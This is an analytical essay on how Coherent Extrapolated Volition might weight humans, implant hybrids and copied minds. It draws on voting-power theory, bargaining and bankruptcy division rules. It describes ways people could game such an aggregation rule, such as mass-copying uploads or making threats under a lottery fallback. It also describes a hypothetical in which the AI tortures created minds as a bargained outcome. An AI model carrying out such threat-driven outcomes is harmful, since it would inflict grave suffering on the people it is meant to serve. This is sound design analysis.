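Governments have made this mistake. From 1958, in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, a forerunner of the European Union, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A motion needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could change the result only if the other countries in favour had exactly 11 votes, but those countries each had two or four votes, so they could never total 11.

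Felsenthal and Machover give France a voting power of 5/16, Belgium 3/16 and Luxembourg 0. If everyone voted at random, Luxembourg would still be on the winning side by luck in 32 of the 64 possible divisions. A hybrid with no power could likewise find that the AI often did what the hybrid wanted, and might mistake this for influence.

*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) points out that Luxembourg was powerless only in weighted votes on proposals from the European Commission. In other weighted votes, at least four of the six countries also had to agree. If only the three large countries were in favour, they had 12 votes between them but still needed a fourth country, which could be Luxembourg.

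The article also calculates voting power when Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg vote as a bloc for whatever at least two of them prefer. Luxembourg's power then rises from 0 to 3/16, equal to each partner's, although its weight stays at 1. A hybrid's influence could similarly depend more on its alliances than on whether its weight was 0.4 or 0.6.

### Large populations

Adding more unmodified humans does not make a lone hybrid's influence proportional to its weight. Lindner and Machover (2003), in *L S Penrose's limit theorem*, consider one lighter voter alongside n voters of equal weight. However large n becomes, the lighter voter has as much power as each of the others if n is even and none if n is odd. Among eight billion people, a single birth or death would switch the hybrid between full power and none. If nobody knows whether n is odd or even, the hybrid has half a human's power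 on average, whether its weight is 0.1 or 0.9.

A hybrid's power gets closer to its weight when there are more hybrids. If three humans vote alongside two hybrids with a weight of 0.5, each hybrid has 43% of a human's power. With ten humans and ten hybrids, each hybrid has 49%.

The reason is that a being with weight w decides a vote only if the others' support falls short of what the motion needs by no more than w. When everyone else has a weight of 1, their support is always a whole number, so a gap narrower than 1 either contains a possible total or misses them all. Many hybrids with a weight of 0.5 fill in the totals between. In a large population the totals form a bell curve, which is nearly flat around the middle, and the chance of landing in the gap becomes proportional to its width. Penrose's approximation for the power of being i is

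wᵢ√(2 / (π(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²))).

Lindner and Machover prove that the ratio of two voters' powers approaches the ratio of their weights as the population grows, provided three conditions hold. A motion must need half the total weight to pass, the weights must take only a limited number of whole-number values, and the values that keep recurring as voters are added must have no common factor greater than 1. Weights of 0.5 and 1 qualify because they can be doubled to 1 and 2.

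This result fails if some voters vote as a large bloc. In one family of examples from Kurz, a shareholder with 20,000 votes faces two million people with one vote each. The shareholder has about 1% of the weight but at least 98% of the power, because the two million independent votes nearly cancel out.

A million hybrids whose implants came from the same company might form such a bloc. If each has a weight of 0.5 and eight billion humans vote by coin toss, the hybrids have less than 0.01% of the total weight but decide almost every vote. The number of humans in favor is typically within about 45,000 of an even split, and the bloc can make up a shortfall of 250,000. With a weight of 0.1 each, the hybrids would still decide 74% of votes.

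Real opinions are seldom as evenly balanced as coin tosses. If 50.1% of the humans favoured one side, they would lead by 16 million votes, and a million hybrids could not change the result even at full weight. An AI that had extrapolated everyone would also know how they would vote, so it would not need to treat their votes as random. Coin tosses are a better model of the designer's position. Felsenthal and Machover distinguish between the power a voter has from the rule alone and the power they have once people's preferences are known, and a designer has to choose the weights before knowing anybody's extrapolated volition.

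CEV favors broad agreement, but the more agreement the AI requires before it acts, the less a low weight limits a being's ability to stop it. *Cases where the Penrose limit theorem does not hold* (Lindner and Owen, 2007) gives counterexamples to the theorem for motions that need some share of the vote other than 50%. Kurz finds the same failure in a population where half the members have a weight of 2 and half have a weight of 1. If these are humans and hybrids, a hybrid in a very large population has 50% of a human's power when a motion needs half the total weight, 52% when it needs two thirds, and 69% when it needs 90%. Under unanimity, everyone with a weight above 0 has a veto, so all have equal power.

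### Critical weights in a sum

A weighted sum takes account of how strongly each being feels, so a low weight never makes a hybrid's wishes irrelevant merely because of how the other weights add up. The choice still flips at a particular weight. If everyone else's combined preference for x over y, after weighting, is P, and the hybrid prefers y by an amount s, the critical weight is

w* = P/s.

In the earlier example of two humans and a hybrid, P is 0.4 and s is 0.6, so the critical weight is two thirds. x wins by 0.004 at a weight of 0.66, and y wins by 0.002 at 0.67.

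A small error near the critical weight has little effect on the weighted total, but it can have a large effect on the hybrid. If the right weight is w and the designer uses w′ instead, the weighted total falls by at most |w − w′| × s. For an error of 0.01, that is at most 0.006. But if the error switches the choice from y to x, the hybrid loses the full 0.6. If x is a plan to shut down thinking implants, the hybrid may lose everything it cares about because its weight was off by 0.01.

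*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) shows that weighted sums tend not to favor the compromises that could avoid such jumps. The paper is about a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but the mathematics is the same for two beings. Suppose plan A is worth 10 to a human and 1 to a hybrid, plan B is worth 1 to the human and 10 to the hybrid, and plan C is worth 5 to each. If the human has a weight of 1, plan C never has the highest weighted sum, whatever the hybrid's weight. If C is instead worth 6 to each, it has the highest sum only when the hybrid's weight is between 0.8 and 1.25. As the hybrid's weight rises from 0 to 1, the value it gets from the chosen plan therefore jumps from 1 to 6 at a weight of 0.8.

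Graded weights can still produce a jump in influence as large as the one they were meant to avoid. If a human and a hybrid divide a resource and each values its share in proportion to the share's size, maximizing the weighted sum gives everything to whichever has the higher weight. A hybrid with a weight of 0.99 gets nothing if the human's weight is 1. The outcome becomes gradual if each extra unit is worth less than the one before. For instance, if the value of a share is its square root, the hybrid gets 20% at a weight of 0.5 and 49.5% at 0.99. So whether a weighted sum gives graded influence depends on what people want, which the designer can't know in advance.

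Jumps also matter less when the AI settles many separate questions. If the critical weights of a thousand questions were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a hybrid with a weight of 0.60 would get its way on 600 of them and one with a weight of 0.61 on 610. That is close to what supporters of graded weights hope for, but a large number of questions gives a hybrid little protection on one that matters more to it than all the others together, such as whether its implant keeps working.

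### Dividing resources and drawing lots

A designer who wants influence to follow weight exactly could give each being a share of the available resources in proportion to its weight. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss this idea in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, using a donor torn between a moral theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. They find it natural to split the money according to how plausible the donor finds each theory. Similarly, a hybrid with a weight of 0.5 could direct 20% of a fund shared with two unmodified humans.

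The method does not work when the options cannot be divided. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, which cannot be partly done. The choice between banning implants and allowing them is similar. Dividing resources can also be wasteful. If a donor splits money equally between a fertility charity and a contraception charity, the two donations may cancel out. Humans and hybrids with opposite aims could waste their shares in the same way, which is why Kaczmarek and colleagues move on to bargaining.

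Random dictatorship, a lottery over who decides, can handle indivisible choices. A hybrid of weight h among three humans has a chance of h/(3 + h) of making the decision, which is 14.3% at a weight of 0.5 and 14.5% at 0.51. There is no critical weight at which this chance jumps, even at 0 or 1. Of the rules considered here, this one comes closest to making influence graded in every decision. However, only the chance of deciding varies smoothly. After the draw, one being gets everything it wants, and the others may get nothing.

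Newberry and Ord soften this by having delegates bargain before the draw, a method they call *proportional chances voting*. Each delegate then votes for one option, which may be a compromise, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even a large majority has a reason to make concessions to a small minority, since the minority's option might win.

*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* quotes Nick Bostrom's original proposal for a parliament of moral theories, which uses a trick to avoid the risk of a freak lottery result. The delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide the outcome, but the option with the most votes wins. Bostrom wanted to remove the "artificial 50% threshold" that lets a majority bloc control everything. Arbital's account of CEV borrowed the proposal as a way of settling disagreements between people.

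### How a small weight can extract large concessions

The imagined lottery prevents a narrow majority from ignoring everyone else, but it also allows the kind of threat that Thomas Cederborg objected to. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg imagines a few fanatics who sincerely want the AI to hurt all heretics as much as possible. If the fanatics' delegates vote for this, everyone has to act as though it might happen. The heretics' delegates therefore prefer to agree on a lesser punishment, which the AI then carries out.

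The lesser punishment can be appalling as long as the AI can think of something much worse. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic will care about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ subjective years.

A little arithmetic shows why a low weight is poor protection. Suppose the majority values a good future at 1, an empty one at 0 and the fanatics' hell at −H. If the fanatics have a fraction p of the total weight, the majority's expected value without a deal is

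(1 − p) × 1 − p × H = 1 − p(1 + H).

If p is 1% and H is 100, as in Arbital's example, the lottery's expected value to the majority is −0.01. The majority would therefore rather give the fanatics the entire future than risk the lottery, provided the fanatics would leave it empty and do nothing worse.

Now suppose the fanatics are hybrids, still 1% of the population, and the designer gives each of them a weight of 0.5. Their share of the weight falls to about 0.5% and the majority's expected value rises to 0.49, so the majority would give up only about half of what it stood to gain. But if the hell were 200 times as bad as a good future is good, the majority's expected value would be −0.01 again. Making the threat twice as bad cancels the effect of halving the weight, and a superintelligent AI could devise very bad outcomes.

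Hybrids need not be any crueller than other people, but a designer might give unfamiliar minds a low weight as a precaution against dangerous wishes. If the fallback is a lottery, this precaution fails against the beings who have such wishes, and it still takes away most of harmless hybrids' say.

In a 2023 addition to the Arbital page, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to use a random dictator as the fallback. He also wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to build CEV.

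Without the lottery, Cederborg notes, any solid majority, however narrow, could again do whatever it liked to everyone else. Cederborg's remedy is to limit which preferences count. The AI would ignore a preference about any person unless the preference expressed concern for that person's well-being or that person approved of the AI taking it into account. The AI would therefore discard the fanatics' wish to hurt heretics before the bargaining began.

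This protection might help hybrids more than a higher weight would. Their neighbours' wish to see them disabled would not count, even if the hybrids had a weight of only 0.1. But Cederborg describes a range of possible designs, not a finished rule, and many wishes are hard to classify. A vote to spend less on electricity is not obviously about hybrids, though it could switch off their implants. The rule also either covers a being or doesn't, so the designer still has to draw a sharp line around the beings it protects.

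### Where the sharp line goes

Grading can also move a sharp line to the points where a weight reaches 0 or 1. The table shows how much a 0.01 change in weight at each end matters to a hybrid.

| Rule | Weight rises from 0 to 0.01 | Weight rises from 0.99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote with two humans | From no power to equal power | No change |
| Majority vote with three humans | No change | From no power to equal power |
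| Unanimity | Gains a veto | No change |
| Weighted sum, dividing a resource valued in proportion to its size with one human | Still gets nothing | From nothing to a tie |
| Lottery with three humans | Chance rises from 0 to 0.3% | Chance rises from 24.8% to 25% |

A designer might try to avoid drawing a line at 0 by using weights that approach 0 but never reach it, as the similarity rule does with an exponential formula. Under unanimity, that would give a veto to anything with preferences, including Shulman and Bostrom's thermostat. With a lottery as the fallback, it would give influence to every being with a terrible enough threat. These rules need a firm boundary around the extrapolation base, which fractional weights cannot replace.

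The best case for graded weights rests on summing weighted votes over many questions. If weights can only be 0 or 1, a being just below the cutoff has no weight on any question. With graded weights, the outcome of each question still changes abruptly at some critical weight, but that weight usually differs between questions, so a being that falls just short on one may still sway others.

A defender of grading could also argue that any practical rule has to assign weight in steps. Many countries let people vote at 18, although people mature gradually, because a birthday is easy to check. Arbital's argument for a simple boundary that people can agree on in advance is similar. A rule with weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 would be almost as simple, and its largest jump would be half a vote instead of a whole one.

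Adding steps does not reduce the expected total error, however. Suppose beings are spread evenly along a scale of humanness, and the AI's measurements are slightly off. With one cutoff, few beings are close enough to end up on the wrong side, but each one that does gains or loses a whole vote. Five evenly spaced cutoffs put five times as many beings at risk, with a fifth of a vote at stake for each, so the expected amount of misplaced weight is the same. More steps are better only if many small mistakes are preferable to a few large ones, which seems right when a whole vote protects a person's basic interests.

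A superintelligent AI would make few measurement errors, so the difficulty of checking is a weaker reason to use steps than it is in human elections. People would still need to understand the rule and agree to it beforehand, which remains a reason for steps. Steps also have an advantage in majority votes, because Lindner and Machover's theorem covers a large population whose weights take only a few values, each shared by many beings. This advantage does not extend to a hybrid alone on its step, whose power would still depend on whether the number of unmodified humans was odd or even.

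## Incentives to copy, merge or stay unmodified

People who know how an AI will weight them can change themselves before it does so. In *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, a short story Wei Dai posted on LessWrong, the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, is a week away from running CEV with equal weight for every human. Its rival Dr. Evil can't build an AI in time, but he can scan his brain and run it on a computer. He decides to make a trillion of these uploads, which would leave the rest of humanity with less than 1% of the weight. He has storage for only a few hundred, but a trillion identical copies compress to little more than the size of one. In case the AI treats identical copies as one person, he gives each a unique experience before adding it to the archive.

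One reader objected that Dr. Evil would be creating a trillion rivals, whose wishes to rule the world would cancel out. That is true only if each copy wants power for itself. If Dr. Evil wants the world arranged in a certain way and doesn't mind who arranges it, all the copies agree. Copying therefore helps people with a cause more than selfish people, which is worrying because people with a cause include fanatics.

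Another reader suggested that the AI could deter Dr. Evil by committing to kill the clones of anyone who tried this. Dai asked whose values would lead the AI to commit to that, since 99% of the weight would already be Dr. Evil's. The reader conceded that the AI might deter later imitators but would not act against Dr. Evil himself. Any protection therefore has to be part of the rule before the AI counts anybody.

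The problem can also arise by accident. A third reader imagined a scientist who has never heard of CEV and copies himself into trillions of branches, each testing one hypothesis. He plans to merge or discard them when he has his answer. If the AI counts people during his search, he has nearly all the votes.

Bostrom and Shulman raise the same problem for ordinary politics. They argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Regulation is less useful to CEV, because the AI cannot control what people did before it started, so the remaining option is to change the weights.

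### Why only proportional weights remove both gains

Suppose each being has a quantity s of whatever the designer thinks should count, such as computing power, and its voting weight is a function w(s). Splitting a being divides its s among the parts, and merging beings adds their quantities together.

If a being's weight w is the square root of its size s, a being of size 1 doubles its total weight by splitting into four quarters, because each quarter has a weight of 1/2. If w is s squared, two beings of size 1/2 have a weight of 1/4 each, and merging doubles their total from 1/2 to 1. The table shows how the total changes under four rules.

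| Weight of a being of size s | One being of size 1 splits into four | Two beings of size 1 merge |
|---|---|---|
| 1, whatever its size | From 1 to 4 | From 2 to 1 |
| √s | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 1.41 |
| s | Stays at 1 | Stays at 2 |
| s² | From 1 to 0.25 | From 2 to 4 |

Only weights proportional to s remove both gains, and the proof is short. Splitting never pays if w(s) + w(t) is at most w(s + t) for all sizes s and t. Merging never pays if it is at least w(s + t). Together, these conditions require

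w(s + t) = w(s) + w(t).

A being of size 1 must then have the same weight as n beings of size 1/n, so each of those has a weight of w(1)/n. Combining m of them gives w(m/n) = (m/n) × w(1) for every fraction m/n. Weights are never negative, so adding to a being can't reduce its weight. If a being's size s is not a fraction, its weight must therefore lie between those of beings whose sizes are slightly smaller and slightly larger fractions, so w(s) = s × w(1).

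Several rules in earlier sections fail this test. Under Dearnaley's abandoned logarithmic rule, a mind a thousand times the size of a human one could raise its total weight from about 1.2 to 1,000 by splitting into human-sized minds. A threshold with equal weight above it creates incentives both to split and to merge. A mind ten times the threshold size can split into ten voters, and two minds that are each half the threshold size can merge into one voter.

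Shulman and Bostrom describe a similar choice for someone who wants to create as much welfare as possible. Many tiny minds are best if welfare grows more slowly with size than the cost of building a mind, and a few giant ones are best if it grows faster. They think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient. Someone buying votes would make the same calculation, so a rule that favoured human-sized minds would encourage people to build as many as they could afford.

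### The same result for creditors

Economists have found similar results for dividing a bankrupt firm's assets among its creditors. Each creditor's claim corresponds to a being's size, and the creditor's payment corresponds to the being's share of influence.

*Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai, 2005) gives the example of a firm with 6 left and three creditors with claims of 1, 3 and 3. One well-known rule divides the money as equally as possible without paying anyone more than their claim, so the creditors get 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If the second creditor first transfers a claim of 1 to the first, the claims become 2, 2 and 3, and each creditor gets 2. Together, the first two creditors now get 4 instead of 3.5. Under the proportional rule, they get 24/7 (about 3.4) with or without the transfer.

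With at least three creditors, Ju and colleagues prove that the proportional rule is the only one that satisfies four conditions:

- No group can gain by moving claims among its members.
- The rule pays out all the money.
- Someone with no claim gets nothing.
- Nobody gets a negative amount.

Ruling out gains by pairs is enough. An earlier theorem by O'Neill, who began this line of research, follows as a special case.

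Dropping the condition about people with no claim permits other rules, including equal division. If the list of recipients is fixed, moving claims between them doesn't change equal shares. A designer could therefore give everyone on the list the same weight without rewarding anyone for becoming larger or smaller. This no longer works if people can add names to the list, as Dr. Evil does.

de Frutos (1999), in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem*, considers mergers and splits directly, and identifies which rules resist one, the other or both. Copies are a special case because they are identical, but protecting against them requires just as much. As Calleja and Llerena Garrés (2022) show in *Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems*, preventing gains from merging and splitting by identical creditors already leaves only the proportional rule, provided that all claims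 are positive fractions or whole numbers.

A designer who was worried about only one of these manoeuvres would have more rules to choose from. *Claims manipulations discriminate between egalitarian rules* (Yin, Calleja and Izquierdo Aznar, 2025) characterises the nearly equal rule in the example partly by its resistance to merging. A rule that makes creditors' losses as equal as possible resists splitting instead. But people who can copy minds can probably merge them too, so a rule for CEV needs to resist both.

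### Quantities that people can make more of

Proportional weights remove the gain from rearranging what a being already has, but still reward it for acquiring more. If weight is proportional to computing power, Dr. Evil gains nothing by dividing one large computer among a trillion copies, but he gains a great deal by buying more computers. A commenter on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* suggested weighting people by how much computation they would perform in future, but admitted that this would still favour those who could afford more of it. The commenter hoped that CEV itself might even out people's computing power, but the rich would have most of the say in that decision.

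Other measures of cognition have the same weakness. People can add memory, run a mind faster or train it in new skills. Counting hours of experience is no better, because a faster mind accumulates them sooner. Even the amount of biological brain tissue would be a poor measure if laboratories learned to grow it cheaply and connect it to a person.

Shares that the AI issues only once, such as the inherited shares discussed earlier, have the practical advantage that their total is fixed. A person can get more only by taking somebody else's, so the remaining dangers are theft, coercion and murder. If a share disappears when its owner dies, people have a motive to kill because a billion deaths would increase everyone else's proportion of the total. If the share passes to an heir, the heir has that motive instead. Another of Dai's readers noted that Dr. Evil could have hacked CEV more easily by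 killing everyone who disagreed with him.

A rule that fixes shares must also deal with involuntary mergers. Suppose Albert forces Bob to merge with him and designs the result to keep Albert's wishes. The total weight is still 2, but all of it now supports Albert's wishes. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes voluntary merging from *annexation*, in which one voter takes over another's weight. A voter with no power can gain complete control by annexing a large enough voter. The AI would therefore need a further rule, for example that shares pass to a merged being only if everyone who joined it consented.

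### What splitting does to voting power

Splitting can change a being's voting power even when its total weight stays the same. Aziz and colleagues measure this with the Banzhaf index and the *Shapley–Shubik index*, which is the chance that a voter turns a losing group into a winning one when voters join in random order. In one set of examples, three voters have a weight of 2 each, and one of them splits into two voters with a weight of 1 each.

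| Weight needed to pass a motion | Power before splitting | Shapley–Shubik power of both parts | Banzhaf power of both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 out of 6 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 5 out of 6 | 33% | 17% | 25% |
| 6 out of 6 | 33% | 50% | 50% |

In the last row everyone has a veto, so splitting turns one veto into two. In the middle row, either of the other two voters can block a motion alone, but the two parts can block it only if both vote against it.

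Aziz and colleagues prove limits on these effects. If there are n voters, splitting in two can multiply a voter's Shapley–Shubik power by at most 2n/(n + 1), which is always less than 2, or divide it by at most (n + 1)/2. With three voters, these limits are 1.5 and 2, and the table contains an example of each. Splitting can also at most double a voter's Banzhaf power.

They also generated random voting bodies with 5 to 24 members. In more than 95% of these bodies, even a simple search found a split that increased a member's Shapley–Shubik power. But fewer than 40% of all the splits they tried were beneficial, so a being that split itself at random would usually lose power.

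Splitting into many parts is harder to limit. According to *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021), large voters that split in any way cannot have a combined Shapley–Shubik power of more than double their share of the weight, but the Banzhaf index has no such limit.

These results overstate the danger from copies that agree, because both indices treat the two parts as separate voters who might take opposite sides. If two copies always vote the same way, they affect the outcome exactly as the original did, whatever power an index gives them. The limits matter more if the copies start to disagree, or if the AI divides resources in proportion to measured power, which is the use Aziz and colleagues have in mind.

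### The joint-bargaining paradox

Bargaining rewards splitting even if the parts agree about everything. Suppose Albert, Bob and Carol divide a resource, each values a share in proportion to its size, and nobody gets anything without a deal. With equal weights each gets a third, so Albert and Bob together get two thirds. If Albert and Bob merge into Albob, with a weight of 1, Albob and Carol get half each. Harsanyi called this the joint-bargaining paradox, because people usually expect better terms when they negotiate together.

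The paradox gives people a reason not to merge, and the same arithmetic gives them a reason to split. A comment on Dai's post describes three people sharing a pie. One of them, Zaire, splits himself in two, so there are four claimants and each gets a quarter. The two Zaires then merge and have half the pie, instead of the third Zaire would have received in a fair division among the original three.

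Additive weights remove this gain in the weighted Nash bargain. If Albob keeps both original weights, the AI maximises s² × (1 − s), where s is Albob's share. The maximum is at s = 2/3, the same combined share as before the merger. The two Zaires would each have a weight of 1/2 and would together get a third of the pie.

But additive weights don't help if every decision must be unanimous, because anyone with a weight above 0 has a veto. A group of k voters out of n then has k/n of the power before merging and 1/(n − k + 1) afterwards, by the reasoning of Aziz and colleagues. If two voters out of three merge, their share of the power falls from two thirds to a half, even if the merged being keeps a weight of 2. A CEV that gave everyone a veto would therefore reward copying, no matter how carefully the designer divided the weights.

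Merging can also benefit people by increasing what they could get without a deal. If Albert and Bob can secure nothing separately but Albob could seize half the resource, Albob gets that half plus two thirds of the rest, or five sixths in all. Two people who cooperated closely might also be able to seize half without merging. The extra share comes from the threat, and no choice of weights would remove the motive to build one.

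### Refusing, hiding and disguising implants

A rule that gives modified beings less weight can discourage modification even among those that never copy or merge. If weight equals the biological share of thinking, the person in case B gives up 40% of a vote by accepting the implant. If the AI divides resources in proportion to weight, they also lose nearly 40% of their share, and some people might refuse an implant that would treat their failing memory. But in a majority vote among billions, losing 40% of one vote is very unlikely to change the outcome, so most people would probably accept the implant.

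The loss is larger for groups. If half of a community of a million people get implants that reduce their weight to 0.6, the community's total weight falls to 800,000, while a community of the same size that forbids implants keeps its full million. Leaders who care about the outcome therefore have a reason to discourage implants even when each member would be better off with one. CEV would then give extra influence to groups that reject the technology, regardless of their other beliefs.

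If the AI measured everybody once, on an announced day, people could also avoid the discount by postponing an implant operation or by switching off an implant they already had. People with degenerative diseases might not be able to do either, so the discount would fall most heavily on those who most needed implants.

People could also hide their implants. A superintelligent AI that could read brains in detail would find them, but people may have to register their modifications long before such an AI exists. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital inspector could examine private hardware, report whether it had found a crime and then discard its other memories. A similar inspector could check implants without revealing their users' thoughts, but many people would still object to having their minds searched in order to reduce their vote.

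A being might instead change what the inspector measures. In case B, the brain performs 60 operations for every 40 by the implant. If the user learns to count silently, adding 100 brain operations for every 40 by the implant, the biological share rises from 60% to 80%. The extra effort doesn't change the user's decisions. Manufacturers could also raise the biological share by selling implants that do the same work in fewer operations. One of Dai's readers described his story as a case in which openly relying on a stand-in for what matters makes the stand-in less accurate, and the same is true here.

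Weights that rise with ability create the opposite problem. Suppose two people divide a resource in proportion to their mental capacity, and each can double that capacity by giving up the equivalent of a tenth of the resource. Doubling raises a person's share from a half to two thirds if the other has not doubled, and from a third to a half if the other has. The gain is a sixth of the resource in both cases, which is more than the tenth given up, so both people double. They still end up with half each, but each has given up the equivalent of a tenth of the resource.

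A deadline would make this race dangerous, because anyone who waited for a safer implant might miss the measurement. Bostrom and Shulman worry that employers, religious authorities, political movements and families will press people to alter their minds, and that some alterations will remove the wish to undo them. Extra votes for enhanced members would give political movements another reason to apply that pressure.

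### Fixing the base at a past date

A designer can remove most of these incentives simply by extrapolating only the people who were alive on some past date and giving each a voting weight of 1. Copies made after that date would get no vote, and members of the group would keep their full weight if they merged or got an implant. The date must already have passed when the designer announces it, because a future deadline would set off a rush to make copies.

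Readers of *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* proposed several dates for fixing the base, including the moment when Yudkowsky introduced CEV, since nobody could have been trying to manipulate it before then. A base fixed in 2004 would exclude everyone now under about 22 and every later mind, however human, that isn't a continuation of someone already in the base.

The date is hard to justify. The commenter who suggested the population of around 2000 then asked why groups that had grown quickly since 1900 should benefit from that growth. Moving the date back to 1900 raises the same question about the century before. Another reader replied that Dr. Evil's increase is different because he makes his copies to influence CEV, whereas people in the past had children for other reasons. That distinction seems right, but it requires the AI to judge motives. It also does not correct for past violence;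 as someone else pointed out, nobody proposes adding a few million Carthaginians to make up for those the Romans killed.

A designer also has to decide what happens to people on the list who have since died. If they drop out, the survivors still gain by killing one another. If they stay, the AI has to extrapolate people whose brains no longer exist, and it may know very little about most of them.

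Two other proposals avoid choosing a date for everyone. One is to start with people conceived without technological help and let their volitions decide whom to add. This would initially exclude people born through IVF, and several readers objected to treating them as suspect when they don't noticeably differ from other people. The other is to extrapolate every human who could exist, so that creating more of them makes no difference. Dai replied that this needs a definition of a human mind. If the designers choose a typical mind and include everything sufficiently similar, they can get whatever result they like through their choice of typical mind. If they use the average of all existing humans, Dr. Evil can shift the average with his copies.

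Even with a past date, people still have a reason to make copies beforehand if they expect the original group's extrapolated majority to admit all human-like minds. The incentive disappears only if they expect the majority to refuse extra votes to copies, and a majority that sympathised with the copies might not refuse.

### Discounting voters who think alike

The AI could admit copies instead of excluding them, but give a group of very similar voters little more than one vote in total. A commenter on Dai's post proposed a series in which the first being with a given goal counts as 1, the next as 1/10, the next as 1/100 and so on. However many copies Dr. Evil made, their combined weight could never exceed 10/9.

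The same rule would reduce the voting weight of any large group of ordinary people who agreed. Another reader compared this to giving each political party one vote, so that a tiny fringe group would have almost as much influence as the Democrats. A third observed that if the AI measured how much information each mind added, people with severe delusions would get very large weights, and the followers of a major religion might together count as one person.

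A rule based on differences in experience would do less damage to ordinary majorities, since people who agree have still lived separate lives. But Dr. Evil has already prepared for that by giving each copy a unique experience. One suggestion was to count only the hours that a copy had not shared with the original. If a person has lived for 300,000 hours, a copy with one new hour counts as 1/300,000 of a person. Ten trillion such copies would count as about 33 million people, too few to overwhelm humanity, although the commenter thought they would. Matching eight billion people would take 2.4 quadrillion copies. That is an obstacle if Dr. Evil is short of storage, but he could also run fewer copies for longer.

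Comparing what beings want, instead of what they have experienced, leaves a different loophole. Suppose the AI uses the earlier formula for correlated voters, in which n beings count as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), and sets ρ to the average correlation across all the wishes it compares. Suppose also that someone makes a million copies that agree about who should rule the world, but gives them random preferences about trivial matters such as colours and music.

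| Trivial wishes compared, besides the one that matters | Average correlation | Weight of a million copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | About 9,900 |

The copies still vote as a bloc on the question their maker cares about, and each trivial difference between them adds to their combined weight. The AI could ignore trivial wishes, but somebody would have to decide which wishes were trivial. It could also measure similarity separately for each question, using only the wishes relevant to it. Everyone who agreed on a question would then count as roughly one voter, so eight billion people who opposed a plan would tie with the single person who supported it.

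Discounts for similarity also discourage agreement, which CEV is meant to find. Albert and Bob count as two voters if their wishes are unrelated, but as one if Albert then persuades Bob of everything he believes. Albert has gained a supporter, but their combined weight is no greater than his was alone. People who wanted influence would do better to stay eccentric, or at least to appear so. Extrapolation would also reduce the weight of anyone whose wishes converged with other people's as they learned more.
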